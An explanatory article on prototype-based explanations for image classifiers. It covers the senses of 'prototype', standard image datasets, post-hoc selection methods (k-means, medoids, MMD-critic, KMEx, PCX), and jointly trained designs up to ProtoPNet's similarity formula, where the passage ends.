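# Prototype-based explanations for image classifiers, and how clear they are on simple and natural images

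## What prototype explanations are and what makes one interpretable

A prototype explanation accounts for an image classifier's decision by showing representative examples that the classifier treats as similar to the input. For example, if a network labels a scan of a handwritten digit as a 4, the explanation is a picture of a typical 4 placed beside the scan. The picture is meant to show that the network assigned the label because its internal descriptions of the two images are close.

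The internal description comes from the encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers). The space of vectors that an encoder produces is its latent space. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) built a digit classifier whose encoder compresses the 784 pixel values of a small greyscale image into 40 numbers. The classifier's prototypes are points in the same 40-dimensional space. The network classifies a new image using the distances between the image's vector and each prototype. In the simplest arrangement, each class has one prototype, and the image is assigned the class of the nearest one.

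In an invented two-dimensional example, the scan is at (0.8, 0.3), the prototype for 4 is at (0.7, 0.4) and the prototype for 9 is at (0.4, 0.6). The squared Euclidean distance, which is the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate, is 0.02 to the 4 and 0.25 to the 9, so the label is 4. To turn distances into probabilities, a network can apply a softmax, which exponentiates the negative of each distance and divides by the total. Here the 4 gets a probability of only 56 percent, although its squared distance is less than a tenth of the 9's. If every coordinate is multiplied by ten, the 4 gets more than 99.99 percent. A latent distance therefore has no unit that a person can interpret, and it is meaningful only alongside the other distances and the rule that converts them into a prediction.

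Comparing pixels directly would be simpler, but small changes to an image can distort the result. A 4 shifted a few pixels to the right overlaps poorly with the original, even though people see the same digit. An encoder can learn to give both versions nearly the same vector. It can also learn groupings that no person would recognise, because a training objective that rewards only correct labels does not reward matching what people see as similar. Researchers call this mismatch between latent and visible similarity the semantic gap.

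### The senses of "prototype"

Li and colleagues call the word "overloaded", and anyone who moves between papers will meet at least five uses of it.

The most literal kind of prototype is a real training image that represents its class, which can be shown without any reconstruction. A second kind is a learned vector, a point in the latent space that training adjusts to help the classifier. There may be no image that encodes to exactly that point, so viewing it requires either a decoder (a network trained to turn latent vectors back into images) or a nearby training image as a substitute. Li and colleagues take an intermediate approach, using learned vectors but requiring each one to lie very close to some training example.

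Both of those are whole-image prototypes. A part prototype stands for a region, such as a beak or a wheel. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the best-known network of this type. Its encoder turns a bird photograph into a 7×7 grid of vectors, and the network compares each prototype with every cell. After a first round of training, a step called projection replaces each learned vector with the latent vector of the nearest training patch from the same class, so that each prototype corresponds to a piece of a real photograph. The term "prototype" is used loosely here too. In *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers on part-prototype models, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) note that a prototype strictly represents a whole object and a part prototype represents a piece of one, but they call both "prototypes" to save space.

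A prototype can also be a distribution. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Rudolf and colleagues, 2025) compares this form with point-like prototypes. With a point, the network computes either a Euclidean distance or a cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors and runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. A Gaussian prototype has a mean and a covariance, which give it a location and a width. The wider it is, the farther a vector can be from the mean and still get a strong response. This makes the prototype harder to display, because a picture of the mean leaves out the width, which helps determine whether an input counts as similar. The paper's own variant, HyperPG, can respond most strongly to a ring of directions around an anchor vector, in which case the anchor itself is not a good example of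 what the prototype detects.

The last use comes from few-shot learning, where a classifier has to handle new classes from a handful of examples. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, define the prototype of class $k$ as the average of its encoded examples:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x \in S_k} f(x)$$

Here $S_k$ is the small set of labelled examples and $f$ is the encoder. The network classifies a new image with a softmax over distances to these averages, as in the example with the 4 and the 9. This works without anyone looking at the averages, and nothing in the method makes them resemble images. In the zero-shot version, the network computes the prototype from a description of the new class instead of example images, so there is no underlying picture to show. Both kinds are prototypes in the technical sense, but they don't explain anything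 to a viewer until someone finds a way to display them.

### Selecting prototypes afterwards or building them in

An engineer can add prototypes to a trained classifier by using its encoder to compute the latent vectors of the training images, then picking a few images whose vectors represent each class well. The classifier and its accuracy stay the same, and its final layers still compute labels without using the selected images. Alternatively, the engineer can design a self-explainable model, which uses the prototypes to make its predictions. Chen and colleagues stress this difference, writing that the explanations their network generates "are actually used during classification".

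Surveys usually label the two approaches "post-hoc" and "intrinsic" or "by design", but the labels are unreliable. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) lists ProtoPNet as intrinsic in its table of image methods but describes it as post-hoc in the text. A safer test is whether the classifier would make the same predictions without the prototypes. If it would, the prototypes were selected afterwards.

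Selecting prototypes works on any network with a usable encoder and can guarantee that each prototype is a real image. Building prototypes into the network requires changing its architecture and training, but it ties the explanation to the network's computation.

### Three questions about interpretability

"Interpretable" covers several properties that don't always occur together in practice. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) say that the concept is not well defined for these systems, and instead test separate properties with human annotators. Elhadri and colleagues divide the quality of a prototype into its semantics and its similarity to the matched part of the input.

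A prototype is clear if a person can name both the thing in the picture and the feature it stands for. A decoded 4 is easy to recognize, but it is much less obvious whether it stands for the open top, the slant or the long vertical stroke. With part prototypes, even the thing in the picture can be hard to name, as when the marked region is a piece of background. The frame around a patch can also give the viewer a clear but wrong idea of the prototype. Davoodi and colleagues found cases where ProtoPNet's rectangle included part of the object although the underlying heatmap highlighted irrelevant background. One remedy is to show several patches for each prototype. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue in *This Looks Like Those* that several examples make a shared property, such as the same shade of blue, easier to pick out than a single patch does, though the viewer still has to identify that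 property.

An interpretable prototype explanation lets a person see why the input counts as similar to the prototype. This can be unclear even when each picture is clear on its own, because the network's similarity score does not show whether shape, colour or texture produced it. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) tries, as its title suggests, to supply the reason, using a separate method that explains ProtoPNet's prototypes after training. Davoodi and colleagues treat a visible match as a separate requirement, since a prototype that people understand can still respond to a region of the input that shows something else.

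A prototype explanation is faithful if the classifier really uses the prototype. This depends heavily on where the prototypes came from, and when they are selected after training, nothing in the method guarantees it. A survey by Bodria and colleagues gives an unintended example. They ran MMD-critic, which picks out typical images and also images that the typical ones represent badly, on a set of small photographs. Many of the badly represented planes stood on white backgrounds, and from this they infer that most planes in the set appear against the sky, which is a reasonable statement about the photographs. They add that the sky background is important for the plane. If they mean that it is important to a classifier, they need other evidence, such as what happens to the prediction when the sky is removed.

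Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, hold that the explanations from a model with built-in prototypes are correct by design, because the explanation and the prediction are the same computation. Their one exception is the step that turns a latent prototype into a picture. This exception matters because most people will look only at the picture.

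A viewer can recognize what a prototype depicts and still misjudge its role in the classifier. In the digit classifier of Li and colleagues, one prototype looks like a 2 when decoded. Each prototype in that network has a weight for every class, and a negative weight means that distance from the prototype counts against the class. This prototype has a weight of −2.69 for the class 2, but −4.82 for 7 and −4.14 for 8, so being far from it counts more heavily against a 7 or an 8 than against a 2. A viewer would need to see the weights as well as the picture to know this.

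### The image sets

Researchers test these methods on a few standard image sets, which differ in how much a prototype has to represent besides the object.

MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28×28 pixels each. Each digit is already isolated and centred on a blank background. Images within a class vary in handwriting, such as the slant of a 4 or where the loop of a 6 closes.

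Fashion-MNIST copies that format with clothing. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, took front-view product photographs from the online shop Zalando, trimmed the edges, shrank and centred each item and converted it to greyscale. They left out white products because these barely stood out from the light background. The dataset has ten classes of 7,000 images each, including T-shirts, pullovers, coats, shirts, bags and ankle boots. The labels come from the shop's silhouette codes, so an item's outline largely indicates its class, although pullovers, coats and shirts have rather similar outlines. In the paper's benchmark, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no learned encoder, reaches roughly 95 percent accuracy on MNIST and about 85 percent on Fashion-MNIST. Since even crude similarity between images is enough to classify most MNIST digits, a good-looking match between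 a digit and its prototype is weak evidence that the latent space is well organised.

QuickDraw is a collection of doodles from Google's online game *Quick, Draw!*, in which players have a few seconds to draw a given word. Researchers often use a version with 28×28 greyscale images on a blank background. The format is as uniform as MNIST's, but drawings within a class vary much more. For example, some players draw a cat as a face with whiskers, while others draw the whole animal, and some drawings are unfinished because the player ran out of time.

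SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains photographs of the ten digits on buildings. Its cropped version has 32×32 colour images with the relevant digit near the middle. Typeface, lighting, blur and wall colour all vary, and neighbouring digits often appear at the sides. Because SVHN and MNIST have the same classes, comparing them separates the effect of photographic clutter from the effect of the subject.

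CIFAR-10 images are the same size, but their content varies much more. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels, with 6,000 for each of ten classes. IBM's documentation lists the classes as airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The photographs keep their backgrounds, and objects appear at different angles, distances and positions. A whole-image prototype for "bird" must therefore show one pose, colouring and setting, or blur several together. The resolution is also low enough that a person may struggle to recognise what is in some of the original photographs.

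The CUB-200-2011 dataset (CUB) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The classes look very similar and differ in small details, which is why researchers developed part prototypes on this set. Chen and colleagues cropped each photograph to the bird and resized it to 224×224 pixels. One cell of ProtoPNet's 7×7 grid then nominally corresponds to a 32×32-pixel square, the size of an entire CIFAR-10 image. A part prototype from CUB can therefore show a bird's head in about as many pixels as CIFAR-10 uses for the whole bird and its surroundings. However, while most viewers know what a bird's head looks like, far fewer know which marks on it distinguish one sparrow species from another.

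## Selecting prototypes from a trained encoder

To select prototypes from a trained network, an engineer first chooses the layer that will supply the latent vectors. Engineers usually use the input to the final classification layer, which is a vector of 512 numbers in ResNet34, a widely used image network. Earlier layers respond more to edges and textures than to whole objects. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) computed prototypes from layers throughout three networks and generally got better scores from the later ones. Convolutional layers output a grid of values for each feature, so the engineer also has to reduce each grid to one number, usually its average or maximum.

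Next, the engineer runs every training image through the encoder, without the random crops and flips used in training, and stores the resulting vectors with their labels. The engineer can group the vectors by true label to see how the encoder represents each class, or by predicted label to see which images the classifier assigns to each class, including its mistakes. The engineer then selects prototypes separately within each group, because clustering all the classes together could mix two classes in one cluster.

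The remaining steps are to choose how many prototypes each class gets and to check whether they cover the class. A simple way to check coverage is to measure the distance from every training image to its nearest prototype and inspect the images with the largest distances. Counting how many images each prototype covers also helps, because a viewer will otherwise assume that five pictures in a row stand for five equally common variants.

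### Centres and medoids

The most common way to select prototypes is k-means clustering. The algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Each round lowers the total squared distance between vectors and their centres. The result depends on the starting positions, so engineers usually run the algorithm several times and keep the result with the lowest total.

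Suppose a class has six training images with the latent points (0,0), (0,2), (1,1), (5,5), (5,6) and (6,5). With two clusters, k-means puts the centres at (0.33, 1) and (5.33, 5.33). No image lies at either centre, so the engineer displays the nearest ones, (1,1) and (5,5), which are 0.67 and 0.47 from their centres.

With one cluster, the centre is (2.83, 3.17), in the empty space between the two groups. The nearest images are again (1,1) and (5,5), but both are now 2.84 away. This prototype matches no real group of images, but a viewer couldn't tell, because the display would show an ordinary training image from one of the two groups. The engineer should therefore record the distance between each centre and the image that stands in for it.

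The same example shows one way to set the number of prototypes. The total squared distance is 69.7 with one cluster, 4.0 with two and 2.3 with three. It reaches zero with six, when every image is its own prototype. The distance falls sharply from one cluster to two and only slightly after that, which suggests two clusters. Real classes rarely have such an obvious stopping point, and the right number also depends on how many pictures a viewer is willing to look at.

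A medoid is the member of a cluster with the smallest total distance to the other members, so unlike a cluster centre, it is always a real image. With two clusters, the medoids here are (1,1) and (5,5), the same images that k-means would display. With one cluster, the medoid is (5,5), whose distances to the other points total 20.6, compared with 21.3 for (1,1). The viewer then sees a real member of the class but learns nothing about half of it. The coverage check shows this gap, since the image at (0,0) is 7.07 away from the only prototype, whereas with both medoids every image is within 1.41 of one.

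Centres suit a classifier that computes distances to the prototypes, since an average summarises a compact cluster well and is quick to calculate. Medoids suit cases where the prototype has to be an image, for instance because an expert will examine it, or where the distance measure has no sensible average. Medoids take longer to find because the algorithm has to compare pairs of images.

### MMD-critic and the images that prototypes leave out

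Both methods show the viewer only typical members of a class. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, argue that prototypes alone rarely convey a complex dataset, and that people also need criticisms, which are images that show what the prototypes fail to capture. Jitkrittum (2017), in a talk on the paper, described prototypes as the majorities in a dataset and criticisms as the minorities.

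Their method, MMD-critic, measures how well a set of prototypes matches the whole dataset with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel, a function $k(x,y)$ that is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For $n$ images $x_i$ and $m$ prototypes $s_j$, the squared discrepancy is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,i'} k(x_i,x_{i'}) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,s_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j,j'} k(s_j,s_{j'})$$

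The first term depends only on the data, so the choice of prototypes doesn't affect it. The second lowers the discrepancy when prototypes lie near many images, and the third raises it when prototypes lie near one another, so a good set has prototypes that are typical of the data and spread out.

Checking every possible set would take too long, so MMD-critic selects greedily, adding the image that most improves the objective at each step. For the same six points, with the kernel $\exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2)$, it first picks (5,5), the middle of the tighter group, which gives a squared discrepancy of 0.57. Adding its neighbour (5,6) would lower this only to 0.41, because the two prototypes would largely duplicate each other. Adding (1,1) lowers it to 0.14, so the method picks (1,1) second.

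To find criticisms, MMD-critic uses the witness function, which compares how densely the images and the prototypes surround a point:

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i k(x,x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_j k(x,s_j)$$

A large positive value means the prototypes under-represent that part of the data, and a large negative value means they over-represent it. The method selects images with large absolute values, using an added term to discourage near-duplicates. In the example, (0,0) and (0,2) both score 0.067, while (5,6) and (6,5) score 0.026. The first criticism is therefore either (0,0) or (0,2), the two images at the edge of the looser group. In a class of handwritten sevens, it might be a seven with a bar through the stem.

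A criticism is an image that the prototypes represent badly. The classifier may still label it correctly, so an engineer who wants to find classification errors has to look for them separately. One of the NIPS reviews of the paper (2016) describes the method as a way to identify examples where a model performs badly, which is accurate only if "model" means the set of prototypes.

MMD-critic suits people who need to know how varied a class is, such as those auditing a dataset. Its results depend on the width of the kernel, since a kernel that is too wide makes all images count as similar, while one that is too narrow makes each image similar only to itself. DEEL-AI's *MMDCritic* documentation describes a ready-made implementation.

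*SPOT*, a related method, gives each selected image a weight that shows how much of the class it accounts for. The pictures and their order don't show this. SPOT searches for a small weighted set with the lowest Wasserstein distance to the data, which is the least effort needed to move one distribution onto the other. For the six points, (1,1) and (5,5) would each get a weight of one half. Each added prototype improves the objective less as the set grows, which guarantees that greedy selection reaches at least 63 percent of the best possible value.

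### KMEx: turning selected prototypes into a classifier

Prototypes selected in these ways describe the latent space, but the network doesn't use them to classify. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023) introduces KMEx (K-Means Explainer), which does. KMEx freezes the encoder, runs k-means on the training vectors of each class, and uses the cluster centres as prototypes. It discards the original final layer and gives each new image the class of the nearest centre, measured by Euclidean distance. To display a centre, KMEx shows the training image with the closest vector.

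KMEx needs its prototypes to classify images, so it is a self-explainable model even though its encoder learned without them. Gautam and colleagues stress that KMEx is a new model and not, strictly speaking, a post-hoc explanation of the old one. If an engineer keeps the original network in service and shows KMEx's prototypes next to that network's outputs, the explanation describes a different classifier from the one making the decisions.

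Gautam and colleagues tested KMEx on seven image sets, using a ResNet34 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Besides sets from the previous section, they used STL-10, which has 96×96-pixel photographs in ten classes, and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces to be classified as male or female. Each class had five prototypes, except in CelebA, where each had twenty. They compared KMEx with a version of ProtoPNet that uses whole-image prototypes, and with ProtoVAE, a network whose prototypes are trained together with a decoder. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method classified correctly, averaged over five runs.

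| Dataset | Original ResNet34 | KMEx | ProtoPNet | ProtoVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.4 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 92.7 |
| SVHN | 92.6 | 92.4 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.6 | 85.3 | 84.9 | 83.0 |
| STL-10 | 91.8 | 91.9 | 88.1 | 85.6 |
| QuickDraw | 86.5 | 86.6 | 87.8 | 85.1 |
| CelebA | 98.5 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 98.6 |

KMEx's accuracy stays within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's on every dataset. This makes sense because a network trained to classify has already separated the classes in its latent space, and five centres per class are enough to mark out the regions. The conversion is also quick. For CIFAR-10, training the network and converting it took 626 seconds in total, compared with 6,441 for ProtoPNet and 6,313 for ProtoVAE.

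The two classifiers can be equally accurate and still disagree on individual images. On CIFAR-10, the original network is wrong on 14.4 percent of test images and KMEx on 14.7 percent. They could disagree on as few as 0.3 percent of images if KMEx repeated all of the original network's mistakes, or as many as 29.1 percent if they were never wrong on the same image. An engineer who hopes to learn about the original network from KMEx should measure how often the two agree.

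Gautam and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that KMEx and the original ResNet34 use images similarly. They applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a class score back through a network and divides it among the pixels that contributed to it. They then measured how far each model's pixel maps diverged from the ResNet34's, with zero meaning identical maps. On CIFAR-10 the divergence was 0.117 for KMEx and 0.896 for ProtoPNet, and KMEx's maps were the closest to the ResNet34's on all seven datasets. Much of this similarity follows from the design, since KMEx shares its encoder with the original. For the same reason, KMEx inherits the original's weaknesses. Its pixel maps were about as robust as the ResNet34's when the researchers replaced pixels with noise.

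Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of clustering algorithm. When they used bisecting k-means, which repeatedly splits a group in two, accuracy fell to 75.1 percent on MNIST and 51.1 percent on CIFAR-10. They suggest that with few prototypes, this method is unlikely to place centres where the data is densest. They consider k-medoids and Gaussian mixtures workable but slow in high dimensions.

KMEx also works on finer distinctions, at least when it classifies whole images. On the CUB bird photographs, with ten prototypes per class, it scored 78.4 percent, compared with 78.6 percent for the original network. A version that classified each of the 49 patches in an image and took a majority vote scored 70.0 percent, and some of its prototypes showed background instead of birds.

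In *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs*, Boubekki and Clemmensen point out that an ordinary convolutional network can count as a self-explainable model, because its final layer already contains something like prototypes. These prototypes don't represent the data accurately, but replacing the final layer with a k-means classifier fixes this without hurting performance. Boubekki and Clemmensen also apply k-means to intermediate layers to map concepts within an image. In *Keypoint Counting Classifiers*, Wickstrøm, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025) likewise turn trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, into self-explainable models without retraining.

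### Prototypes that never come first

Gautam and colleagues noticed that many networks with built-in prototypes contain some that are never the most similar prototype for any training image. They call these prototypes ghosted, and measure them as

$$\text{ghosting} = 1 - \frac{\text{prototypes that are most similar to at least one training image}}{\text{all prototypes}}$$

In the six-point example, suppose a classifier had prototypes at the two good centres and a third at (2.83, 3.17). Every image is closer to one of the first two, so the third would be ghosted and the score would be one third. If the third prototype were displayed as its nearest training image, it would look as legitimate as the others.

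The next table shows the percentage of ghosted prototypes, together with a diversity score on which lower values mean more varied prototypes.

| Dataset | Ghosted: ProtoPNet | Ghosted: ProtoVAE | Ghosted: KMEx | Diversity: ProtoPNet | Diversity: ProtoVAE | Diversity: KMEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 61.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 58.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
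| SVHN | 49.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| STL-10 | 22.1 | 64.2 | 0.0 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| QuickDraw | 15.6 | 56.1 | 0.0 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| CelebA | 69.5 | 33.5 | 0.0 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

On MNIST, about 30 of ProtoPNet's 50 prototypes are ghosted. A viewer who looked through all 50 would be misled about how many variants of each digit the network distinguishes. KMEx has no ghosted prototypes on any dataset, which is almost inevitable because k-means places each centre in the middle of a group of training images.

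ProtoPNet's ghosting rates are much higher on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST than on CIFAR-10, but ProtoVAE's results are evidence against simple images being the cause. ProtoVAE's rates jump on STL-10, QuickDraw and CelebA, the only three sets where Gautam and colleagues replaced its own smaller encoder with a ResNet34. The encoder may therefore explain the jump better than the images do.

The measure also means different things for different classifiers. In KMEx, only the nearest prototype determines the label, so a prototype that is never nearest doesn't affect the label of any training image. ProtoPNet and ProtoVAE add up weighted similarities to all their prototypes, so one that always comes second can still change the result. For those networks, ghosting shows that a prototype is never the best match. Showing that the network doesn't use it requires another test, such as deleting the prototype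 and rerunning the classifier.

### What the diversity score captures

The diversity score is meant to detect prototype collapse, in which several prototypes converge on nearly the same point. For each of the $M$ prototypes $p_i$, Gautam and colleagues take its similarities $s$ to all the prototypes, itself included, and convert them to probabilities with a softmax. They then compute the entropy $H$, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread:

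$$D = \frac{1}{M\log M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H\big(\text{softmax}(s(p_i,p_1),\dots,s(p_i,p_M))\big)$$

The score is near 0 if each prototype resembles only itself and near 1 if each resembles all the prototypes equally. KMEx scores 0.00 on six of the seven sets. FLINT, a network that learns a dictionary of attributes alongside its classifier, scores above 0.94 on all seven.

Like the softmax probabilities for the 4 and the 9, these scores depend on the scale of the latent space. The two centres in the six-point example are 6.6 apart, which gives a score of 0.015. If the encoder produced the same arrangement at a tenth of the size, the score would be 0.93, even though the clusters and the displayed pictures would be the same. A score of 0.00 for KMEx therefore means that its prototypes are far apart in that encoder's units. The pictures may still look alike, and the score isn't a fair way to rank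 networks whose latent spaces have different scales. Gautam and colleagues accept part of this limitation when they describe the score as a test of whether a model meets its own notion of diversity.

In one of their experiments, the score contradicted how diverse the prototypes looked. They ran KMEx on ProtoPNet's latent space for MNIST, replacing its trained prototypes with k-means centres. The score rose from 0.17 to 0.34, which should mean less diversity. But they judged the pictures of the new prototypes drastically more diverse, because ProtoPNet's originals had looked repetitive, especially for the digits 1, 4, 5 and 7.

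CelebA allows a more independent check because its images come with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes. Gautam and colleagues counted how many attributes appeared among the training images representing each model's prototypes. ProtoPNet's count stayed at 32 with 12 or more prototypes, while KMEx kept capturing more attributes as its number of prototypes grew. When they ran KMEx on the latent spaces of the other networks, it also represented combinations of attributes more accurately as they added prototypes. This is better evidence that clustering covers the variety within a class, although few image sets have the labels needed to repeat the test.

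Gautam and colleagues say that their scores don't replace looking at the images, because a model's interpretability still depends on visual analysis of the prototypes and their similarity to the test images. In one of their examples, the prototype matched to an STL-10 bird responded to the head, beak and eyes but also to part of the sky. None of the scores in their tables measure whether a viewer noticed the sky.

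### Clustering what the classifier uses

A latent vector records the features the encoder found in an image, including those that had little effect on the label. Dreyer and colleagues designed Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX) to cluster images instead by the features that contributed to the decision.

PCX calculates a relevance for each feature in a layer. One simple rule multiplies the feature's activation by its gradient, which is how much the class score changes when the activation changes slightly. In a photograph of a horse in a field, for example, a grass feature might have an activation of 6 and a gradient of 0.1, while a mane feature has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 1.5. The grass feature is three times as active, but its relevance is 0.6 and the mane feature's is 3. Scaled to add up to 1, the relevances are 0.17 and 0.83. Clustering by activation might group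 this image with other grassy scenes, whereas clustering by relevance would group it with other horses that the network recognised by their manes. Dreyer and colleagues mostly use LRP, which produced results similar to or better than this rule's in their tests.

For each class, PCX then fits a Gaussian mixture to the relevance vectors. This resembles k-means, but each cluster has a covariance as well as a centre. Each cluster is a prototype, which Dreyer and colleagues interpret as a typical strategy for predicting the class. PCX displays each prototype using the training image closest to its centre, along with example images for its most relevant features. Subtracting the centre from a new image's relevance vector shows which features were more or less relevant than is typical for that strategy. In one case, the network used water more than usual, and the colour red less, to identify a flamingo.

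To compare relevances with activations, Dreyer and colleagues took groups of eight related ImageNet classes, such as eight kinds of cat, and fitted eight prototypes to each group. They then measured how often held-out images matched the right prototype, which would happen 12.5 percent of the time by chance. With LRP relevances, the rates were 56, 67 and 71 percent in the three networks, compared with 25, 42 and 36 percent for averaged activations. Part of this advantage probably arises because a relevance vector already depends on the class whose score the method traces back. The relevance prototypes also concentrated on fewer features, which makes them easier to describe, but they were somewhat less stable when recomputed on different subsets of the data.

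The Gaussian mixture contributed less. Plain k-means on the same relevances succeeded 56, 63 and 67 percent of the time, so using this simpler method lowers the success rate only slightly on this test. The covariances helped more with spotting unusual images, especially with few prototypes, but Dreyer and colleagues warn that the estimates become unstable without plenty of data.

In their examples, a single prototype represented ImageNet's "fireboat" class as boats spraying water. Adding more produced a separate prototype for boats that weren't spraying. Across classes, extra prototypes improved coverage but made the results vary more between subsets of the data.

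PCX is most useful when people can easily recognise a prototype but not its role. In ImageNet's "carton" class, the most characteristic feature was a faint grey watermark covering the whole image, but a person would naturally assume that the prototype stood for the box. PCX also found tigers mislabelled as tiger cats, and a cluster of cats sitting in cartons, for which the network used cat features as evidence of a carton.

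Unlike KMEx, PCX keeps the original classifier, which doesn't use the prototypes. The relevance calculation links the prototypes to the classifier's decision, so an error in that calculation would carry over into the prototypes. When Dreyer and colleagues switched off the features ranked highest by the nearest prototype, the class score fell slightly more with LRP relevances than with activations, which modestly supports the ranking. People still have to name each feature by looking at example images, and Dreyer and colleagues consider it an open question which features are easiest to interpret.

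*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) extends PCX from classifiers to networks that outline or locate objects. It uses the same clustering, and flags unusual predictions by their distance to the nearest prototype. There is less evidence for PCX on small images. Dreyer and colleagues used CIFAR-10 mainly to test whether PCX could detect images from unrelated datasets, and an existing method did this slightly better on average. Most of their example images are ImageNet photographs, which are much larger.

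## Training the prototypes together with the latent space

Clustering uses whatever latent space the classifier's training produced. When the encoder and the prototypes train together, training can also arrange the latent space around the prototypes. It does this by gradually lowering a number called the loss. In the designs below, the main part of the loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. Cross-entropy measures only how well the network predicts the correct labels, so making the prototypes meaningful to people requires other loss terms or extra training steps.

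ProtoPNet, ProtoVAE and the digit classifier by Li and colleagues introduced many of the terms and steps that current designs reuse or try to replace.

### A decoder and two distance terms

The digit classifier contains an autoencoder, which pairs the encoder with a decoder that rebuilds each image from its 40 numbers. A prototype layer stores 15 prototypes and computes the squared distance from the encoded image to each. A final layer multiplies the 15 distances by learned weights to get a score for each digit, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The learned weights determine which digits each prototype affects; the engineer doesn't assign prototypes to classes.

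Because the final layer works with distances, the network classifies largely by elimination. The prototype that decodes to a 0 has a weight of −25.66 for the class 0. An image at a squared distance of 2 from that prototype loses about 51 points from its score for 0, while an image very close to it loses almost nothing. When Li and colleagues gave the network a picture of a 6, the three nearest prototypes all decoded to 6s, and it gave class 6 a probability of 99.99 percent.

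The loss has four terms:

$$L = E + \lambda R + \lambda_1 R_1 + \lambda_2 R_2$$

$E$ is the cross-entropy, and $R$ is the average squared difference between each image and its reconstruction. The $\lambda$ values set how much the other terms count, and Li and colleagues used 0.05 for all three on MNIST. The last two terms concern the prototypes $p_1,\dots,p_m$ and the encoded training images $f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)$:

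$$R_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_i \lVert p_j - f(x_i)\rVert^2 \qquad R_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_j \lVert f(x_i) - p_j\rVert^2$$

$R_1$ pulls each prototype towards its nearest image, because the decoder is trained only on encoded images and a prototype far from all of them could decode to anything. $R_2$ pulls each image towards its nearest prototype, so that every image has a reasonably similar prototype to serve as its explanation.

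The network needs both $R_1$ and $R_2$ because $R_1$ does not penalize duplicate prototypes and $R_2$ does not penalize a prototype far from every image. Suppose, in the clustering example with six latent points, that two prototypes both sit at (5,5). $R_1$ is 0, because each lies exactly on an image, but $R_2$ is 19.7, because the other group of images is far away. Moving one prototype to (1,1) leaves $R_1$ at 0 and lowers $R_2$ to 1. Adding a third prototype at (20,20) then raises $R_1$ to 140 but leaves $R_2$ at 1, because no image has the new prototype as its nearest.

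A small $R_1$ doesn't guarantee that a decoded prototype resembles its nearest training image. Li and colleagues argue that a continuous decoder should turn two very close latent vectors into similar-looking images, but continuity doesn't limit how quickly the picture changes between them. The engineer should therefore compare the two pictures directly. Training also computes $R_1$ only within small random batches, because searching the whole training set at every step would take too long.

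To test the two terms, Li and colleagues trained the network to classify computer-rendered cars by viewing angle, using 11 angles. Judging by eye, they found that without $R_1$ the decoded prototypes didn't look like real images, and without $R_2$ some prototypes resembled each other and the set didn't fully represent the cars. With both terms, the prototypes showed cars at different angles, all in the same average colour. They conclude that the network treats colour as unimportant for telling the angle.

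The interpretable parts reduced accuracy only slightly. On the car images, the network scored 93.5 percent, compared with 94.2 percent for a version without the decoder and prototype layer, a difference of one image in a test set of 154. On MNIST, it scored 99.22 percent, compared with 99.23 percent for an ordinary convolutional network of similar complexity.

### ProtoPNet: from whole images to patches

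Chen and colleagues removed the decoder because it failed to produce realistic prototype images when trained on natural photographs. ProtoPNet displays patches of training images instead.

Its encoder consists of the convolutional layers of a network pretrained on ImageNet, followed by two small additional layers. Each cell of the 7×7 grid holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. Every species has ten prototypes, which makes 2,000 for CUB, and each prototype is a vector the size of one grid cell. The network computes the squared distance $d^2$ between a prototype and each cell, and converts it into a similarity:

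$$s = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

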